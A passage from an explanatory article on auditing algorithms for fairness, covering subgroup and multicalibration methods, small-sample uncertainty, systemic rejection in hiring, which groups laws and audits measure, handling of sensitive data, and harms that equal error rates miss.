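Kearns and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can find the worst subgroup in every possible dataset. Ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice, but a model may pass only because the search missed a subgroup. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact search, which can guarantee that it has found the subgroup with the highest score in the data but may take much longer.

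Both teams also use their audits to train fairer models. Kearns and colleagues alternate between finding the subgroup with the largest violation and retraining the model with a penalty for it. The result is a random mixture of models, so two applicants with identical files could get different decisions. Němeček and colleagues produce a single model simple enough for people to read. Whenever the search finds a subgroup over the limit, they add a rule against that gap and solve the problem again. Fewer than ten such rules were often enough.

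### Multicalibration

A similar problem affects scores. The bank that scored applicants only by neighbourhood had scores calibrated by race, but it still turned away reliable Black borrowers. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed *multicalibration*, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated for every sufficiently large subgroup that a simple rule can pick out from the data. A rule might combine four attributes, and they need not be protected ones. The procedure corrects an existing model's scores:

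1. For each subgroup, sort people into bands by score.
2. In each band, compare the average score with the share of people who actually repaid.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, move the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Start again, because correcting one subgroup can upset another that overlaps with it. Stop when every subgroup is within the tolerance.

For example, if 200 women over 50 have scores of about 0.30 and 90 of them repaid, the procedure adds 0.15 to their scores. Each correction reduces the average squared error, so the process must end, and the final scores are at least as accurate as the original ones. Multicalibration therefore avoids the loss of accuracy that often comes with equalising error rates, but it doesn't make those rates equal.

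Few companies adopted multicalibration at first. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons: users had to define every subgroup by hand, the software was slow with many subgroups, and the method could make predictions worse. The paper's version, which Meta uses in hundreds of models, needs only a list of features and finds the badly calibrated regions itself. In live tests, it beat a standard calibration method for 24 of 27 models. On another of Meta's platforms, it reduced a common measure of prediction error for 89% of more than 120 models. These results show that multicalibration is practical at a large scale, but they measure overall performance and don't show which groups benefited.

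Multicalibration also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that it addresses discrimination introduced while a model learns, not discrimination already in the data. The hospital model that predicted costs could be calibrated for cost in every subgroup and still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

### Too few people to measure

Both methods protect only subgroups above a certain size, because small samples give unreliable results. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, so an audit of 10,000 people has only about ten people in each, even if they are spread evenly.

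If a model accepts a share *p* of *n* people in a sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). For a measured rate of 50%, this gives:

| Yes-or-no attributes | Subgroups | People in each, out of 10,000 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | ± 2 points |
| 5 | 32 | about 313 | ± 6 points |
| 8 | 256 | about 39 | ± 16 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 | ± 31 points |

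With ten people, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 384 people in each subgroup, or more than 390,000 in total. Estimating error rates takes even more data, because a false positive rate is calculated only from the members of each subgroup who lack the property.

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) get 2,592 subgroups from an ordinary European list of six attributes. They combine three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a person is transgender, with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, and leave out age.

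### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

The *intersectionality problem*, as Himmelreich and colleagues describe it, is that auditors need to check combinations of attributes, but the resulting groups are often too small for the measured rates to mean much. They argue that a fairness metric should meet three requirements:

- **Minimal justice.** It should not set a lower standard for disadvantaged groups than for others.
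- **Consistent conceptualisation.** It should apply its own idea of fairness without exceptions. A metric based on equality, for instance, shouldn't allow severe inequality for a few people.
- **Incentive compatibility.** It should not reward developers for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong.

The audit by Kearns and colleagues multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. With a limit of 0.01, it can never flag a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if the model rejects all of its members and accepts everyone else. Collecting more data on a group can also raise its score, even when the model treats the group no worse than before. In one of Himmelreich and colleagues' examples, a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group. If that group is 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007.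 If the developer collects more records and the group becomes 20% of the data, the score rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014).

Kearns and colleagues introduced the weighting because nobody can reliably estimate the gap for a very small group. Without a reliable estimate, an auditor shouldn't conclude that a model treats the group unfairly or certify that it treats the group fairly. An audit with only two results, pass and fail, has no way to report that a group was too small to judge.

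Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests of whether a model performs well enough for every group, rather than equally well for all of them. The optimist's test starts from the presumption that it does, and the pessimist's from the presumption that it doesn't. Either presumption stands until the data show otherwise. Suppose a model is right for 70% of the people sampled from a group, and the standard is 65%. With 1,000 people, the plausible values for its accuracy across the whole group run from about 68% to 72%. These are all above the standard, so the model passes both tests. With ten people, they run from about 46% to 94%, so the model still passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's, because its accuracy could plausibly be below 65%.

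The choice of test depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it, so it can't be decided from the data. The pessimist's test seems more suitable when a wrong decision could deprive someone of income, because the developer is usually better placed than the people affected to collect more data, and the test rewards the developer for doing so. In principle, the optimist's test could reward developers for having less data, but in experiments on standard datasets, both measures tended to improve as the researchers added data.

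More recent methods also account for uncertainty, but they differ in which side benefits when the evidence is unclear. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian test for small groups, where the usual approximations fail. The paper is part of a thesis by Ferrara (2026), *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which describes a "no-power zone" where there are too few data to reject the assumption that a model is fair. Reporting which subgroups fall into that zone would be more honest than listing them as having passed.

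*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If a measured gap is 20 points and its plausible range is 12 to 28, the gap counts as 12. If the range is instead −11 to 51, the gap counts as zero. The paper's training method likewise puts most of its penalty on gaps with strong evidence, so that a model doesn't lose accuracy by correcting random noise. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it can also count a real gap of 20 points as zero when the subgroup is small.

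Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, use four possible recommendations instead of two: correct the model, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing for now. The choice depends on the size of the gap, its uncertainty, the number of people in the subgroup and the costs of acting or waiting. In simulations, this method reduced the average cost of wrong decisions by 19% compared with reacting to the measured gap alone. For small subgroups, the most useful addition is the option to collect more data, but someone still has to collect it, and a subgroup may have too few members for more data collection to help.

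Auditors who can run the model themselves can use paired tests to partly make up for a shortage of real cases, because they can write as many files as they need for even the rarest combination of attributes. The journalists in Rotterdam tested the profile of a migrant mother this way. But such tests can't measure how often the model is wrong about real people, and they would be difficult with pymetrics, since nobody knows how to rewrite someone's gameplay so that it differs only by race.

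### Rejected for every job

Auditors may miss a harm that falls on individuals, however finely they divide the groups. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation for any of them, an outcome Bommasani and colleagues call *systemic rejection*. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, the rate was 4%, or about 20 people.

Some people will be rejected everywhere through bad luck, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. Suppose three positions reject 50%, 40% and 30% of their applicants. If a rejection from one position did not affect the chance of rejection from the others, someone who applied to all three would be rejected everywhere with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. The researchers did this calculation for each applicant, using the rejection rates of the positions the person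 had applied to, and averaged the results.

By a rough calculation, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, compared with the 10% observed. Among people who applied to ten, about one in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. The researchers' more careful baseline was also significantly below the observed rate for every number of applications.

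One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models often scored the same gameplay. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, and a person rejected by such a model at one company would get the same score at another company using it.

The independence baseline doesn't show how much of the excess is unfair, or how much comes from having a single vendor. Applicants differ in ability, so employers deciding entirely separately would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. There, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere closely matched the baseline. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the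 differences in quality that would make separate employers agree. A better comparison would follow real applicants through employers that use different vendors.

The researchers also ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them, so people who failed everywhere they actually applied might have succeeded by applying more widely. In a simulation where people applied to positions connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

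### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that systemic rejection is a good objection to shared algorithms. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too. Suppose three candidates compete for two jobs at different firms. Each firm hires one person, so one candidate gets no job whether the firms share a ranking or use different ones. A shared ranking leaves out the candidate in last place, but if the rankings are random, every candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out under either system.

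When firms share a ranking of applicants, the total number of jobs doesn't change, but the same person can stay out of work for longer. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one job each, and a shared ranking leaves one of them out. If the jobs last a year and the same three people then apply to two new firms, the shared ranking leaves out the same person again. With new, independent rankings, someone else would be left out two times in three. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment damages people's health and finances and makes later interviews less likely, so concentrating rejections on a few people can do more harm than spreading them out. They have no data on who was eventually hired, so their study can't show that pymetrics increased unemployment.

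Hedden and Raghavan also point out that shared algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics study, for example, could follow people across 156 employers only because one company had given each applicant a single identification number.

Group fairness metrics can't detect systemic rejection because they don't track whether two rejections went to the same person. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B each apply to the same four positions, and every position recommends 50 people from each group. If all four recommend the same people, 50 members of each group are rejected from every position. If the recommendations are spread evenly, everyone gets two. In both cases, each group's selection rate is 50% at every position and the impact ratio is 1. An employer checking its own position would see no difference between the two cases, and neither would an auditor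 who pooled all 800 applications.

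## Which groups get measured, and who is left out?

Before auditors can compare groups, they need a list of groups and a record of who belongs to each. Most take the list from a discrimination law or from the fields a database already contains. Besides the missing data on race, Bommasani and colleagues report that 52% of pymetrics applicants have no recorded gender. Their results by race cover four groups, and each of the remaining racial categories made up less than 2% of applicants.

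### Where the categories come from

The 1978 hiring guidelines leave out religion, age and disability. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on discrimination at work, covers religion, and other federal laws protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over.

EU directives protect more groups at work than in the market for goods and services, which includes loans. A bank that refused people loans because they were gay would not break any EU equality directive, although it would break the national law of many member states.

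| Rule | Groups it covers |
|---|---|
| Title VII (US, employment) | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin |
| 1978 guidelines (US, hiring and promotion) | Race, sex, ethnic group |
| Local Law 144 audits (New York City, hiring and promotion) | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two |
| EU directives on employment | Sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
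| EU directives on goods and services | Sex, racial or ethnic origin |

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The auditor computes impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, even though the city's human rights law prohibits discrimination on all four grounds.

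The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900 people, even though a group that size is large enough to estimate its selection rate to within about 2 percentage points. The auditor still has to publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

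Few employers publish audit reports. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports. The law lets each employer judge whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

New York City's law takes its categories from those that large companies must report to the federal government each year, under a rule that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to abolish in December 2026. The city may now need to list the categories in the law itself.

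### US enforcement in December 2026

In US law, a practice has a *disparate impact* if it looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

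The department's lawyers went further in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to the employer's likely intent. It argued that this pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Under its reading of Title VII:

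- Selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be related to the job, and the employer only has to show that they rationally serve a valid purpose.
- The person suing must show that the specific practice caused the gap.
- The person suing must also identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and produce a smaller gap.

The pymetrics study would not meet the last requirement, because it identified no such alternative.

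The EEOC has moved in the same direction. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The final rule that SHRM reported in December rescinds the guidelines, removing the federal source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gave January 2027 as the planned effective date and described a separate proposal to stop requiring employers to keep hiring records by race, sex and ethnicity.

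None of this repeals Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so workers and state agencies can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that only Congress or the Supreme Court can change that. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the government's equal employment agencies dispute the opinion's reading of Supreme Court decisions.

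An employer that hasn't noticed a bias can hardly have intended it, so an agency that pursues only intentional discrimination will leave most hidden biases to private lawsuits and the states. Evidence from paired tests may hold up better in court than evidence of gaps between groups. Title VII forbids decisions made "because of" race or sex, and a paired test shows that changing only the apparent race or sex changed the decision. But courts haven't settled whether that is enough when nobody at the company intended it.

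Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". Its list of protected groups was much longer than the federal one and included people with limited English, who are missing from nearly every audit. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 to allow time for changes, so the rules companies now have to follow may differ from the 2024 wording.

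### The EU's postponed duties

The EU AI Act treats systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. This requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment published in July delayed it to 2 December 2027.

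Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore sell a hiring model in November 2027 and never have to carry out the check, as long as it left the model largely unchanged.

According to the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay occurred because the technical standards that providers need and the national bodies that will assess compliance were both late. The amendment also made it easier for companies to use sensitive data to look for bias, and that part is already in force. Until December 2027, a provider may check its hiring model for ethnic bias, but the Act doesn't require it to.

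### People whom nobody records

Most fairness methods need to know which group each person belongs to. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* that this assumption fails for sexual orientation and gender identity. Employers and banks seldom ask about them. People who are asked may not answer truthfully, because disclosure can lead to losing a job or, in the more than 60 countries that criminalise gay sex, to imprisonment. The researchers add that some of these characteristics may be impossible to measure, since people's identities change and labels differ between cultures.

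A model can disadvantage people even when nobody has recorded their sexual orientation. Tomasev and colleagues cite a study of Perspective, a Google tool that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Perspective rated the tweets of some well-known drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because the drag queens used words that are friendly among themselves but insulting elsewhere. The researchers could make this comparison because drag queens perform in public. It would be much harder to check whether a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants who keep their orientation private.

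Disabled people are also missing from most records, and the category "disabled" is too broad to be useful for some purposes. A timed game may be easy for a deaf applicant and impossible for a blind one, and an average for all disabled applicants would hide that difference.

A paired test doesn't depend on those records. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 two versions of a CV, one with extra achievements connected with disability, including a leadership award and a scholarship. The additions should have helped, but GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first only about a quarter of the time. The test used one person's CV and a small number of runs, so it is good evidence that the bias exists but not of how common it is. It also covers only applicants who mention their disability, so it would not detect any bias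 against someone with an unexplained two-year gap for medical treatment.

### Castes inside the category "Asian"

Categories designed in one country can miss the main divisions in another. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other experts on India. They found that fairness research had largely taken its groups, data and legal ideas from the West. In India, caste is a major basis of discrimination, alongside religion, class and gender. Surnames, occupations and neighbourhoods can be proxies for caste.

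Interviewees raised a more basic problem with the data, which adding caste to the list of measured groups would not fix. About half of India's population had no internet access at the time, and women often shared a phone with their families. A lender that scores people by their phone use would have no data on some women and would confuse others with their relatives.

The same gap affects people of Indian origin abroad. US audits count people from both the bottom of the caste system (Dalits) and the top (Brahmins) as Asian. Suppose a model selects 20% of Dalit applicants and 60% of other Asian applicants, and one Asian applicant in ten is Dalit. The selection rate for Asian applicants is then 56%, which looks unremarkable if the rate for white applicants is 58%. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, but California's governor vetoed a similar bill that year, arguing that existing law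 covered it.

Tests of language models suggest that developers have paid less attention to caste than to race. In a test reported by *MIT Technology Review* in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 filled the gap in 105 sentences with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin". It chose the stereotyped answer in 80, for example making the clever man a Brahmin and the sewage cleaner a Dalit. Like the forced choices in Bai and colleagues' tests, this test shows the direction of a bias better than its effect on real decisions.

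In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about events such as Indian weddings, instead of giving it forced choices. Dominant castes and Hindus appeared even more often than their share of the population would predict, and prompts meant to encourage diversity only partly corrected this. These are harms of representation. To find out whether a model also makes Dalits less likely to get jobs or loans, researchers would need to run paired tests with surnames, as they already do for race in the United States.

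### Groups that only a model creates

Wachter (2022), a legal scholar, argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that models also sort people into groups that, unlike sexual minorities and castes, have no history as social groups and often no name. She calls these *algorithmic groups*. A model may treat dog owners differently from other people, or users of one web browser differently from users of another. Some of these groups are defined by combinations of clicks and scrolling speeds that nobody could describe.

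Discrimination law usually protects characteristics that people can't change or shouldn't have to change, and many of these have been grounds for oppression. Owning a dog doesn't meet this standard, but Wachter argues that membership of an algorithmic group can be just as hard to escape in practice. A man who is refused a loan because of his browser doesn't know that it counted against him, so he can't switch, and the rule may have changed by his next application. He also can't join with others in the same position, since none of them know they have anything in common.

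This account convincingly explains why such people have no effective way to complain, but it makes the number of possible groups almost unlimited. Any model that distinguishes between people puts some of them in a worse-treated group, and some of those distinctions are justified. For example, a lender should be able to treat people who have missed payments differently. Auditors can't check every algorithmic group, so they need some way to pick out the ones that matter, such as asking whether the feature that defines a group has a plausible connection to the decision.

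People who write without AI may be one group that fairness metrics leave out. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. The human judgements help check whether the AI-written descriptions were simply better, in which case people should favour them as strongly. However, the study had only 13 human judges, and the models it tested are now old.

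In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the same language model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. If 20% of the applicants who wrote their own were shortlisted, 25% to 32% of those who used the employer's model would be. The impact ratio would be between 0.81 and 0.63, so the largest gap would fail the four-fifths test if anyone applied it to applicants who write their own résumés.

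The effect could harm or help familiar groups. People who can't afford the best models, or don't know that using one would help, would be at a disadvantage. But an immigrant who writes imperfect English could use a model to avoid the penalty for informal writing that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions. An employer's usual records don't show who used AI, so the employer can't tell from them which effect is larger.

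### People who never applied

A selection rate covers only people who applied. Suppose 100 men and 40 women apply for a job, and a model selects half of each group. The impact ratio is 1, even though the model selects 50 men and only 20 women. If another 60 equally qualified women never saw the advertisement, testing the model will not show that they are missing.

Algorithms can leave people out before the screening starts. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) placed a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They targeted both sexes, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click on it, so lack of interest wasn't the reason. Advertisers bid against each other for attention, and young women cost more to reach because many companies want to sell to them. A system designed to show the advertisement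 as cheaply as possible would therefore show it to more men, even if nobody at Facebook or among the advertisers intended this.

Some people start an application but don't finish it. Bommasani and colleagues had to remove applications without a score from the pymetrics data because there was no result to study. If some applicants gave up because they couldn't see or control the games, they would be missing from every selection rate in the study. The researchers don't report who the excluded applicants were. A vendor could find out more by recording where people stop and letting them say why.

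In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that workers who never applied for a job could still be compensated if they could prove that the employer's known discrimination had deterred them. The ruling does not help a woman who never saw the job advertised. An auditor could look for missing applicants like her by comparing the people who applied with qualified people in the local workforce, but the two groups may differ for many reasons unrelated to the employer.

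### The risks of recording more

Organisations can identify missing groups by asking people which groups they belong to, but records made to protect people can also be used to harm them. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded religion for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers then used them to find Jews. Today, a leaked list of gay employees or an insurer's file on disabled customers could seriously harm the people listed, even if the organisation collected the data only for an audit.

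EU data protection law therefore restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so they are much easier to audit. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which the July amendment added, allows organisations to process special categories to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
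- The organisation limits who can see the data and how they can be reused, and protects them with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of their retention period if that comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI models. The amendment's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, which may be biased without counting as high-risk. The article itself does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias. In January 2026, before the amendment passed, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that any such use of sensitive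 data remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

These protections are sensible, but they make repeated audits difficult. If a bank corrects a bias in March and then deletes its data on customers' ethnicity, it can't use those data to check in September whether the bias has returned. It would have to ask customers again, and those who answer may differ from those who answered the first time.

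In the United States, the main objection to recording employees' race and sex is that employers misuse the data. Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, told NPR that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know the race and sex of its employees. She says the commission can still subpoena data during an investigation. But investigators have often used employers' annual reports to decide whom to investigate, and Karla Gilbride, the commission's former general counsel, expects enforcement to slow without them. A subpoena also can't obtain data that an employer never recorded.

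### Inferring the missing attribute

An auditor can estimate people's race from their names and addresses without asking them. US lending regulators have done this because federal rules generally prohibit lenders from asking applicants about race except for mortgages. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures.

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A man with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. His surname alone gives even odds, but his address makes him four times as likely to be white as Black. The estimated probability that he is Black is therefore 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

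Auditors' guesses about which group a person belongs to are often wrong, and the errors distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose a model selects 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, and the auditor's guesses are right 80% of the time. If the errors are random, the first group's measured rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 56%, and the second group's is 44%. The measured gap is then 12 points, while the real gap is 20.

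In practice the errors are systematic. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) inferred race from location alone for mortgage applicants whose true race was known. Assigning each person the single most likely race generally overstated the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. One likely reason is that the method labels people as Black mainly when they live in heavily Black neighbourhoods, where lenders may reject more applicants of every race. Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods, who may be approved more often, are counted as white. Using the probabilities instead of a single label tended to underestimate the gap, but this error was easier to analyse.

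Inferring race is useful for a first estimate of racial gaps in a large population, as long as auditors know the direction of the error. New York City doesn't accept inferred data in its audits, which avoids this error but leaves out everyone who declined to state their race. Inferring sexual orientation is a bad idea even if it works, because a program that could reliably identify gay applicants from their files would expose people who had chosen not to say, and anyone who obtained it could use it to persecute them.

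### Leaving the data with someone else

Another option, proposed by Veale and Binns (2017) in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World*, is for a trusted third party to hold the sensitive data. The company sends its decisions to the third party, which links them to that data and sends back only totals.

A Dutch case shows how an agency's decisions can be tested for ethnic bias even when it doesn't record ethnicity. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile used a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The agency had no data on ethnic origin, so Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by migration background, without disclosing any student's origin. The totals showed that the agency had selected students with a non-European background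 more often. The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination.

That solution relied on a national statistics office with reliable records and a legal basis for linking them. No such office has records of sexual orientation or caste for everyone who applies for a job. A private third party would also have to work within the EU's rule against giving others access to sensitive data. The rule seems to prevent a company from passing on data it collected under Article 4a, but people could still consent to give their details directly to an independent auditor.

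Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. Suppose each applicant's answer is 1 if they belong to a certain group and 0 if they don't. They split it into two numbers that add up to the answer, ignoring thousands. A member might send 370 to the company and 631 to an auditor, which add up to 1,001. A non-member might send 845 and 155, which add up to 1,000. Each number looks random by itself. If the company rejects only these two applicants, its numbers for them add up to 1,215 and the auditor's add up to 786. Together these make 2,001, so one of the two was a member.

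Neither side learns which one unless the two sides share their individual numbers. The method works for up to 999 people, and a larger modulus allows more. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) used related techniques to check and train models. But a total can still reveal someone's answer if the group is tiny, and people have to be willing to answer.

### Searching without labels

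Auditors can also look for people whom a model treats badly without first deciding who they might be. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Dutch student grants in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*. The tool works roughly as follows:

1. Start with everyone in one cluster.
2. Split a cluster into two, so that people with similar recorded features stay together.
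3. Keep the split if it separates people with worse results, such as higher risk scores, from the rest.
4. Repeat until further splits no longer help or the clusters become too small.
5. Check the worst cluster on records that were not part of the search, and have experts examine what its members have in common.

The last step guards against clusters that look badly treated only by chance. The researchers' simulations confirmed that skipping this kind of check can lead to finding biases that don't exist.

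On data covering more than 250,000 students, the tool found clusters that reflected the known disparity between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what to look for. Without the totals from Statistics Netherlands, they would have had only a cluster of students with certain types of education and distances from home, and someone would have had to suspect a link to migration.

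The method also works only if the hidden group differs from other people in the recorded features. It could find an unnamed algorithmic group that no list of protected attributes would include. It would probably miss gay applicants if their files looked like everyone else's and the bias came from a few words in a cover letter that the database didn't record. If the tool compares error rates instead of risk scores, it also needs the true outcomes, which a welfare office has only for the people it investigated.

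## Which harms remain when the scores are equal?

Even if an auditor knows everyone's group, has complete records and finds the same selection and error rates in every group, the system can harm people. It may demean some of them, and its mistakes may hurt some people far more than others. The developer may have equalised the rates by making a good service worse, or the system may have a purpose that no set of rates could justify.

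### Harms that are hard to count

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two co-authors introduced the distinction between harms of allocation and harms of representation, and argued that researchers were concentrating on the first and neglecting the second. Later writers added *harms of quality of service*, which occur when a system works less well for some people even if it doesn't deny them anything.

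Recent studies have measured all three kinds of harm. The 29-point gap in recommendations for Black applicants at some pymetrics positions is a harm of allocation. The extra false alarms that Lotfinia and colleagues found for some racial groups in chest X-ray models are a harm of quality of service. The overrepresentation of dominant castes in GPT-4 Turbo's stories about India is a harm of representation.

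Of the three, representation is the hardest to turn into a metric. Researchers could compare how often each caste appears in the stories with its share of the population, but that wouldn't measure how the stories portray people. A model could write 100 stories about Dalits and 100 about Brahmins and make every Dalit a cleaner. Counting occupations would catch that, but a story can portray a cleaner respectfully or a doctor demeaningly, so somebody has to read it and judge. Readers will disagree, partly because the same words can be friendly or cruel depending on who uses them. Aiming for zero demeaning stories isn't enough either, because a model could achieve that by never mentioning the group, which is another harm of representation.

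Identical treatment can also demean people. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that segregating prisoners by race is neutral if it affects every race equally. An auditor who compared how often the prison segregated each race would have found no gap. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites the case to show that a policy's message can matter as well as its material effects.

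### What a mistake costs

A false positive rate counts every wrong flag equally, however much it harms the person. If a welfare office stops payments during an investigation, a claimant with savings may only have to answer a letter, while one without savings may miss the rent. Suppose the first loses €50 and the second loses €500. The table compares two invented models, each applied to 100 honest claimants with savings and 100 without.

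| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags, people with savings | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong flags, people without savings | 10 | 6 |
| Average cost per person with savings | €5 | €8 |
| Average cost per person without savings | €50 | €30 |
| Total cost | €5,500 | €3,800 |

Only model 1 has equal false positive rates, but model 2 has a smaller gap in average cost (€22 instead of €45) and does less harm overall, even though it wrongly flags two more people. Claimants with savings could still object that the office investigates them on weaker evidence.

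In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) make such harms explicit by giving each combination of decision and outcome one value for the decision-maker and another for the person affected. They point out that wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant may do more damage to someone with few other opportunities. Their method then calculates the available trade-offs so that people can see them before choosing a policy.

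In an example with German credit data, a lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit if fairness meant making the worst-off group as well off as possible, but less than 75% if it meant removing the gap between groups entirely. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to other principles, including prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

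These results are only as accurate as the values used to calculate them. A lender can look up its own losses, but it has to ask rejected applicants how much the rejection harmed them, and it has an incentive to underestimate that harm.

The harm also depends on what officials do with the model's output. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that judges may ignore a risk score or depart from it in biased ways. Suppose a tool flags 30% of defendants in each of two groups, but judges detain 90% of the flagged defendants in one group and 60% in the other. They detain 27% of the first group and 18% of the second, even though the tool flags both groups at the same rate.

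### Building metrics from harms in medicine

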